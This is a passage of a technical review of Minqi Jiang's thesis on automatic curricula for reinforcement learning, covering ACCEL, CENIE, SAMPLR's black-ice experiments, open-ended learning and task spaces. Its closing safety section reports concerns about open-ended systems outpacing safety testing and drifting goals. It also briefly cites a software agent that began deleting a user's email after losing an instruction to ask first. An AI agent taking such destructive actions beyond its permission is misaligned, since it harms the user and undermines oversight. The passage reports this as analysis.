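Like POET, ACCEL evolves courses, but it trains a single student for all of them. It needs one GPU, whereas POET used 256 CPU cores, and it replaces POET's hand-chosen score limits with estimated regret. Jiang puts ACCEL's training steps at under 0.05% of POET's in one place in the thesis and under 0.5% in another. Parker-Holder and colleagues give the same two figures.

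The larger share is more plausible. ACCEL took 2.07 billion steps, so the larger share implies that POET took more than 400 billion steps, and the smaller share implies more than 4 trillion. Each update of a POET agent tests 512 variants for up to 2,000 steps each, or up to about a million steps in all. With 20 agents, 400 billion steps would allow about 20,000 rounds of updates, and 4 trillion about 200,000. Wang and colleagues stopped their direct-training runs after 16,000 updates, which suggests that POET's own runs were closer to 20,000 rounds than 200,000, although POET also spends some steps testing transfers.

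For a closer comparison, Jiang trained ACCEL for 50,000 updates with POET's original five settings, which leave out stairs. By POET's thresholds, a course is "extremely challenging" if it combines high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. The share of such courses in ACCEL's store rose during training, but ACCEL stores courses for their high estimated regret, whether or not the student can finish them. On new courses of this kind, ACCEL's student succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for Robust PLR and 2% for ALP-GMM, an earlier curriculum method.

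ACCEL did worse on levels taken from POET. On six extremely challenging settings that POET agents had solved, its average success rates ranged from 0 to 12%, although nine of the 10 training runs produced at least one success. The test favored POET because each of its agents had to solve only one fixed course, while ACCEL's student faced a new random course with the same settings on every attempt. But Jiang did not test POET's specialists on a wide range of courses, so their expected lack of generality is only inferred from how POET trains them. ACCEL produces levels of similar difficulty with much less computation, but its student masters few of them.

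### Adding novelty to regret

ACCEL also doesn't push directly for variety as POET does. In a small grid world with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues found that descendants of just ten starting levels could make up much of the top levels in the store. Using a larger store and including some new random levels reduced this concentration and improved test results.

Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, offer a more deliberate remedy called CENIE. It measures a level's novelty by what the student experiences there, not by the layout of the level. CENIE records recent pairs $x=(s,a)$ of situation and action, and fits a probability distribution $p$ to them as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. If the student's play on a level produces the set of pairs $X$, the level's novelty is

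$$N = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\log p(x).$$

The score is high when the student does things, or gets into situations, that have been rare in its recent training. CENIE then mixes two replay probabilities, one based on novelty and one on estimated regret:

$$P_{\mathrm{replay}}=\alpha P_N+(1-\alpha)P_R.$$

In the walking task, Teoh and colleagues found that ACCEL mostly replayed easy and moderate courses, even though its editor could make harder ones. This weakens the comparison with POET, because that comparison was based on the levels ACCEL stored rather than the ones it used for training. With CENIE, ACCEL replayed more challenging courses as training went on, and its student did better on five of the six test courses and equally well on the sixth. In ordinary mazes, ACCEL with CENIE beat plain ACCEL on all eight tests. On 51×51 mazes, CENIE gave ACCEL no clear advantage, but it raised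 Robust PLR's success rate from below 10% to nearly 50%.

The largest reported gain came on the Formula 1 racing tracks, where CENIE raised Robust PLR's average return from 392 to 553 over five runs. Using novelty without regret gave 465. The 392 baseline is questionable, because Robust PLR averaged 534 on the same 20 tracks in Jiang's own experiments, after slightly less training, and CENIE's advantage over that figure is small.

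Novelty also can't fully replace regret. In the walking task, a version of ACCEL that selected levels by novelty alone did worse than ordinary ACCEL. Wider experience doesn't always produce a better student either. Robust PLR with CENIE covered 55% of a map of situations and actions, compared with 48% for ACCEL with CENIE, but the ACCEL student walked better. Teoh and colleagues suggest that ACCEL makes better use of new experience because its levels get harder in small steps.

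### When practice teaches the wrong odds

Choosing training levels by regret or novelty changes how often events occur in training. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that must learn to handle black ice. Ice is rare on real roads, so a good curriculum would include more of it than real roads do. But the car can't see black ice in advance, so if it learns that any stretch of road may well be icy, it will drive very slowly even in fine weather.

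They use the term *curriculum-induced covariate shift* for the mismatch between the distribution of situations in the curriculum and the one the student will face in use. The thesis covers this under the title "Aligning Curricula", where "aligning" means making the student's decisions fit real-world frequencies, not making an AI system share human values.

The shift does no harm if the student can observe the feature in question. Let $\bar P(\theta)$ be the true probability of a level and $\tau$ everything the student has observed and done so far. By Bayes' rule,

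$$\bar P(\theta\mid\tau)\propto \bar P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

A curriculum replaces $\bar P(\theta)$ with its own distribution. This makes no difference if $\tau$ identifies the level, because only one level fits the observations. For example, a teacher can oversample sharp bends without biasing a driver who sees them coming. The shift matters only for features that $\tau$ leaves uncertain, which Jiang and colleagues call *aleatoric parameters* and write as $\theta'$, and only if it changes the best action. The analysis also requires the curriculum to give nonzero probability to every case that can occur in reality.

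One simple fix is to let the teacher choose the visible parts of a level and to draw the hidden parts from their true distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. This keeps the probabilities of the hidden parts correct, but the student gets hardly any practice on ice.

### Learning from fictitious transitions

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the teacher choose the ice as well, and corrects what the student learns from it. Suppose that the student has reached some point on a replayed track, with history $\tau$. It chooses an action $a_t$ as usual, and the real episode continues on the teacher's track. For the policy update, however, SAMPLR imagines a different current state, drawn from what someone with the same history should believe under the true odds:

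$$\mathcal B(s_t\mid\tau)=\sum_{\theta'}\bar P(s_t\mid\tau,\theta')\,\bar P(\theta'\mid\tau).$$

A second simulator starts from this state $s'_t$, applies the same action and returns a next state $s'_{t+1}$ and a reward $r'_t$. The student learns from this *fictitious transition* instead of the one on the teacher's track.

The car can therefore practice often in the situations that follow a skid, but what it learns about the road ahead reflects the true odds given its experience so far. It should expect more ice after meeting several icy patches, but can drive normally if it has met none. Jiang adapted this technique from Off-Belief Learning, a method that prevents cooperating agents from inventing private signals that new partners can't understand. The teacher in SAMPLR corresponds to the partner, because its choices would otherwise mislead the car about the world.

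If $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of histories that the curriculum produces, the training objective becomes

$$\bar U_{\mathcal D}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\bar U(\pi\mid\tau)\bigr],$$

where $\bar U(\pi\mid\tau)$ is the expected return after $\tau$ under the true odds. A policy can respond to each history separately. A policy that maximizes this average must therefore act optimally after every history that the curriculum produces. Changing $\mathcal D$ changes how much practice the student gets in each situation, but not which action is best there.

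Jiang proves a stronger result for a teacher that finds the levels with the most regret. If the student comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on those levels, it does so on every level that can occur, however rare. Jiang measures returns under the true odds given what the student has observed, so the benchmark is the best driver who can't see the ice, not one who knows where it is. Training on the true distribution guarantees only that the *average* return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so a policy could still fail badly on a rare kind of road.

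These results require more than Robust PLR did. The developer must know the true distribution of the hidden features, perhaps from past records or the rules of a game of chance. This partly gives up UED's premise that nobody knows the distribution of features, although the teacher can still choose the visible features without knowing theirs. The method also needs a simulator that can return to any chosen state and a belief model that gives accurate probabilities. Like Robust PLR's guarantee, the stronger result assumes a teacher that finds the highest regret.

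### Fruit and black ice

Jiang first tested the problem in a game with up to eight rooms. The student had to kick open locked doors and, in the last room, eat either an apple or a banana without knowing which was correct. The apple was correct in 70% of levels and earned 3 points, while the banana earned 10 when it was correct. Always choosing the apple has an expected return of 2.1, and always choosing the banana has 3. If a curriculum makes the apple correct 80% of the time, the apple's expected return rises to 2.4 and the banana's falls to 2, so the apple looks better.

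Robust PLR repeatedly changed which fruit was usually correct. A search for regret should do this, because once the student settles on one fruit, levels where the other fruit is correct have more regret. After 200 million steps, its students had the worst results of the three methods tested. Domain randomization kept the true odds, but its return leveled off at about 1 because its students struggled to get through the rooms. Naive grounding kept the odds fixed while the number of rooms increased, and its students learned to choose the banana. Robust PLR was harmed less when the true odds were further from the point where the two fruits are equally good.

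This experiment shows that the bias is real, but it can't show an advantage for fictitious transitions. The hidden fruit affects only the final reward, so SAMPLR and naive grounding are equivalent in this game.

The methods performed differently in the racing experiment. Jiang added invisible, frictionless ice to the car-racing game, so the car could neither brake nor accelerate on icy tiles. Each track had its own ice rate $q$, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution. On average, about 6% of tiles are icy, and only about one track in 2,000 has an ice rate above 40%. Each method had 10 runs of 5 million steps. The table gives average returns on the Formula 1 tracks, which the students had not seen in training.

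| Ice on test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under normal conditions and did better on icy tracks, with a statistically significant advantage at ice rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. However, no method produced good driving when most of the track was frozen.

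Robust PLR failed in the opposite way from the overcautious car in the opening example. Its students encountered less ice than those trained on random tracks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the teacher chose clear tracks more often because they allow higher returns, which leaves more room for regret. A regret-based curriculum can make a student too confident as well as too cautious, and a developer may not be able to predict which.

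The experiment used an ideal belief model. At every step, the second simulator copied the exact physical state of the car and redrew the ice from the exact probabilities. This isolates the effect of fictitious transitions, but Jiang did not test the effect of the errors a developer would introduce by estimating those probabilities from data.

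## From curricula to open-ended agents

Every method described so far chooses levels from a single simulator. A student that masters every maze the simulator can build has nothing left to learn there, however good its teacher is. In the first and last chapters, Jiang asks how learning could continue past that point. Chapter 7 draws on *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022), which makes the argument at length.

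They define generality by comparison. One agent is more general than another on a set of tasks if it meets a minimum standard on more of them, and does at least as well as the other agent wherever that agent meets the standard. They want a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense. Their case for how to get one has four premises:

1. To become more general, a system needs training data from ever more tasks.
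2. Any fixed dataset or simulator eventually runs out of new tasks.
3. A learner can find the data it would learn most from.
4. Some task space is wide enough for this search to go on indefinitely.

Agents don't always need more training tasks, because skills transfer to new ones. ACCEL's students, for example, solved many mazes far larger than any they had practiced on. A better learning algorithm can also learn more from the same data. But transfer has limits, and Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent's skill at Minecraft is no reason to trust it to drive a car.

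### Two loops

In reinforcement learning, exploration usually means trying unfamiliar actions within one environment. Jiang and colleagues propose *generalized exploration*, which extends the idea to the search for training data of any kind. They divide that search into two loops.

The inner loop, *prioritized training*, chooses among data the system already has. It might replay the most informative experiences in reinforcement learning, or pick the examples the model is least sure about in supervised learning. The outer loop, *active collection*, obtains data the system lacks. It could add new situations to a simulator, gather new labeled examples or have a generative model produce them, with or without human help.

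One framework can cover both supervised and reinforcement learning because a supervised problem is a reinforcement learning problem that lasts a single step. The input is the observation, the predicted answer is the action, and the reward is higher when the error is smaller.

The running example is a virtual assistant that talks with users and runs errands for them on websites. It first learns from recorded conversations and demonstrations of web browsing. After its release, the developers look for requests and websites that it handles badly, collect more data on those, and add them to its datasets and simulator. The assistant then trains mostly on the data it can learn the most from, and the cycle repeats.

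Retraining on whatever data came in wouldn't be enough, because the assistant's own behavior determines what comes in. Suppose it finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages, gets better at using them and eventually stops going anywhere else. Let $\phi$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal D(\phi)$ the data that its behavior generates and $\mathcal L$ its error. Training is stuck at any $\phi^*$ for which

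$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\phi^*)}\bigl[\mathcal L(Z,\phi)\bigr].$$

The model is already the best fit for the data it generates, so retraining on that data changes nothing. Active collection solves this problem by finding data on which the model does badly.

In the thesis, Jiang places automatic curricula in the outer loop because they search for new levels. Jiang and colleagues are more cautious in the position article, where they describe UED as a mixture of the two loops and call its data collection limited because it can only produce new settings of a fixed simulator.

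### How far fixed data can go

A fixed dataset is always incomplete and goes out of date as the world changes, so Jiang and colleagues expected models trained on such data to show "unavoidable brittleness". They thought simulators might be even more limiting. More data reliably improved the performance of supervised models, but Jiang and colleagues knew of no similar results for reinforcement learning agents on new tasks.

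Large language models are the strongest evidence against this premise. They learned mainly from text people had already written, yet they can answer questions, write programs and hold conversations on almost any subject. They can also search the web for information newer than their training data.

Jiang replies that this text came from exploration too. People learned to write it through years of trial and error, and a language model learns from the results. In a 2022 interview, Imbue's *Minqi Jiang, UCL*, Jiang similarly said that supervised learning has an exploration problem, which researchers assume some outside process has already solved.

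This reply shows only that someone has to explore, and that need not be the learner. As long as people keep solving new problems and writing down the answers, a model can keep learning from them. The argument is stronger for problems that nobody has solved or written about. Developers now commonly train a model on human text and then use reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. Jiang and colleagues had proposed much the same order for their virtual assistant.

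Some developers also let the model decide what to try. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a system from Induction Labs that explored a computer terminal on its own. A model trained on the results of that exploration beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out terminal benchmark. That stage of training used no human-supervised data, though earlier stages may have. Induction Labs developed its own method, which resembles Jiang's outer loop.

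### Choosing data in harder environments

After the papers behind the thesis, Jiang helped to extend PLR to three other kinds of reinforcement learning:

- MAESTRO covers two-player competitive games, where the value of a level depends on the opponent. It keeps past opponents, each with its own store of levels, and its students beat those whose curricula covered only levels or only opponents.
- WAKER covers model-based learning, in which an agent practices inside a learned simulation called a world model. It trains the world model on the environments that it predicts worst, because the largest prediction error limits the agent's largest regret on later tasks.
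- GROOVE covers meta-learning, in which a program learns part of the learning algorithm itself. It favors mazes where the learned algorithm falls furthest behind a standard one, and the result trained better Atari players than the same method without this curriculum.

These build directly on the thesis. So does a 2023 DeepMind project that used Robust PLR in XLand, a very large task space, to train agents that improve over several attempts at a new task.

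Tests in other demanding environments went less well. Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) built *Syllabus*, a software library that adds curricula to existing training code. They used it to compare domain randomization with PLR, Sampling for Learnability and Learning Progress, an older method that favors tasks on which the student's success rate has recently changed. They tuned each method separately for each environment.

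On ten Procgen games, only PLR beat training on random levels. In Crafter, a simplified Minecraft, about 90% of the tasks were made impossible. Students given random tasks learned almost nothing, and those trained with PLR improved slowly. Sampling for Learnability did significantly better than Learning Progress.

No method produced a lasting gain in the two most complex environments. In NetHack, a dungeon game that can take people more than 50,000 steps to win, PLR did about as well as random selection. The other two methods learned faster at first but ended with lower scores. In Neural MMO, a simulated online world with 128 agents, none of the methods for choosing maps did well compared with random maps.

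Sullivan and colleagues suspect that these curricula controlled the wrong thing. Two games of NetHack with the same seed can diverge within a few steps, so the seed hardly determines the game's difficulty. In Neural MMO, the other agents may matter more than the map. A handmade sequence of progressively harder rewards did improve on the game's default reward by several measures. This explanation also fits the better results in XLand, where a task specifies goals as well as a layout. The comparison may have disadvantaged the two methods that rely on success rates, because outside Crafter they had to use a rescaled game score instead.

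Sullivan (2025) observes in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains* that nearly every major success of reinforcement learning in difficult games used a curriculum. But many of those curricula came from human experts or from self-play, in which an agent's opponents improve along with it. The tests therefore show that an automatic method can do little unless someone has first given it something useful to vary, not that curricula are useless in complex worlds.

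### A space of all possible tasks

Jiang regards the lack of a *universal task space* as a major obstacle. The most promising candidate in the thesis is the space of all tasks written as programs, where the code defines what the agent observes, what its actions do and what earns a reward.

A programming language can express any task that a computer can simulate, but useful programs are hard to find because most random code won't run and most of what runs would be pointless. Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier POWERPLAY proposal searched jointly for new tasks and for programs to solve them, but Jiang and colleagues think that search would take far too much computation. Jiang suggests starting instead from a language model trained on code, which has learned what sensible programs look like.

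In the position article, Jiang and colleagues describe the task $m^*$ that a student with policy $\pi$ should train on next:

$$m^*=\arg\max_m\Bigl[C(m,\pi)+\alpha_D\sum_i\Delta_D(m,m_i)-\sum_k\alpha_k\,\Delta_G(m,\bar m_k)\Bigr].$$

The first term, $C$, is learning potential, which should be high when the student has room to improve, can learn efficiently and won't have to unlearn what other tasks require. The second term rewards diversity by measuring the distance $\Delta_D$ from the best tasks found so far, $m_i$. The third, called *grounding*, penalizes distance from example tasks $\bar m_k$ that people care about. The weights $\alpha$ balance the terms. The formula describes the goal of the search, but Jiang and colleagues don't offer a specific method for reaching it.

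The proposal seems to bring back the original problem, since a language model also learned from a finite human dataset. Jiang acknowledges this, and adds that these models are expensive to run and that a model retrained on its own output may stop changing. A partial answer is that a program can generate experience its author never had, just as a page of chess rules still produces new games after centuries of play.

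Researchers have since built parts of this scheme. OMNI, which Sullivan and colleagues also tested in Crafter, uses a language model to select tasks worth learning given what the student can already do. A 2024 successor has the language model write new tasks as code. Both extend Learning Progress, so they are similar to Jiang's work but not mainly derived from it. *Dreaming in Code* is closer to UED because a language model writes new versions of a game world as code and learnability guides the curriculum.

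Learned world models could also supply tasks. Google DeepMind's Genie (2024), which several of Jiang's co-authors worked on, learned from videos of games to generate playable worlds. Genie 3 (2025) creates 3D worlds from written descriptions and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. The first Genie doesn't choose which worlds a student needs. A generated world also has no reward until someone adds a way to recognize success, and regret can't be estimated without a reward.

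The link to UED is clearest in the choice of practice questions for language models. Suppose a model tries a math question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above its average on that question. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, no attempt scores above the average and the model learns nothing. If the model's success rate is $p$, the variance of its score is $p(1-p)$, which is the question's learnability.

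In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Foster and colleagues (2025) found that, for this reason, many questions in common training sets give no signal. They adapted Sampling for Learnability to favor questions the model sometimes solves, and training improved. Their method builds on UED research, but it covers only the inner loop because the set of questions is fixed.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the model invent the questions too. A single language model proposes problems about short programs and then solves them, while a code interpreter checks the answers. The reward for proposing a problem is $1-p$ if the model solves it in a share $p$ of its attempts, and zero if the model never solves it. This reward resembles regret, since one success proves that a perfect score is possible. But the method works only on tasks whose answers a computer can check,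 and these fall far short of a universal task space.

### New to whom?

A system could invent tasks forever without inventing any worth learning. This is an old difficulty with open-endedness, because what counts as interesting novelty is subjective. The set of real numbers is endless, for example, but few people would find a list of them interesting. Jiang counts a new task as interesting if it lies at the frontier of what the student can do. This test is practical and excludes trivial variations.

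A later definition, from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), also makes the observer explicit. A system is open-ended for an observer if its products are novel and learnable. They are novel if, whatever the observer knows now, some later products will be harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier products helps the observer predict the later ones. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Position* and accept that it makes open-endedness depend on who is observing.

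In these terms, Jiang makes the student the observer. This provides a way to measure novelty but doesn't make it valuable. As Jiang acknowledges, an agent could keep learning to solve new mazes without becoming more capable elsewhere. Grounding, in the formula above, steers the search away from this outcome. But people choose the example tasks and their weights, so the subjective judgment has moved to that choice.

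### Jiang's open questions

Jiang ends the thesis with five questions:

1. Does the robustness that UED produces carry over to the real world? All the evidence so far came from simulators.
2. How can developers build a generator that keeps inventing tasks? It should store only the most useful ones, in a form that grows much more slowly than the number of tasks.
3. How should a system decide what data to acquire next? It needs a good objective and an efficient way to search an enormous space.
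4. How should an agent interact with an open-ended task space? Its observations and actions will keep changing, and it may have to invent its own tools.
5. How can researchers measure open-ended learning? Many existing measures track novelty, which can increase without any gain in ability.

Estimated regret may not be the right objective for deciding what to acquire next. Regret-based curricula assume that the student can learn any high-regret task they propose, but this assumption often fails when rewards are very hard to find. Minimax regret is also flawed as a decision rule because adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options ranks highest.

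For example, suppose the ice-cream vendor could also order hot chocolate, which earns 400 in the cold and nothing on warm or hot days. The best possible payoff in the cold rises from 250 to 400, so the large order's regret there rises from 150 to 300. The medium order's largest regret is still 250. The vendor now switches from the large order to the medium one, even though hot chocolate is the worst choice of all, with a largest regret of 750. Jiang notes that nobody yet understands how much such reversals matter in reinforcement learning.

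### Safety

Jiang hardly discusses the dangers of a learner that sets its own tasks. The thesis mentions the safety risks of training in the real world and the need to balance open-ended exploration against robustness or safety in a particular use. In the position article, Jiang and colleagues ask how a deployed system can collect data safely, but they worry that biased data will produce harmful models, not that the system may pursue dangerous tasks.

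Later authors give safety a central place. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* argues that researchers must work on safety and open-endedness together, because the solutions may depend on how the system works. Sheth and colleagues reason from the definition of open-endedness that if some future products will always be harder to predict, a safety test today can't show that later products will be safe. They also warn that the system's goals may drift, that its results will be hard to trace, and that no system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once. They recommend continuous testing, oversight that adapts with the system, and limits on how much each new product may differ from earlier ones. They accept that open-ended search can also help safety by exposing a model's weaknesses, but don't think this removes the need for precautions. Their real-world examples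 come from current software agents, including one that began deleting a user's email after losing an instruction to ask first, which was a memory failure rather than a result of open-ended search. They also assert the three-way trade-off without proving it, and a less predictable product isn't necessarily more harmful. Their point about testing is stronger, and it applies directly to an outer loop that keeps adding tasks nobody has examined. It applies much less to PLR and ACCEL, which train a student for a fixed kind of reward inside a closed simulator.
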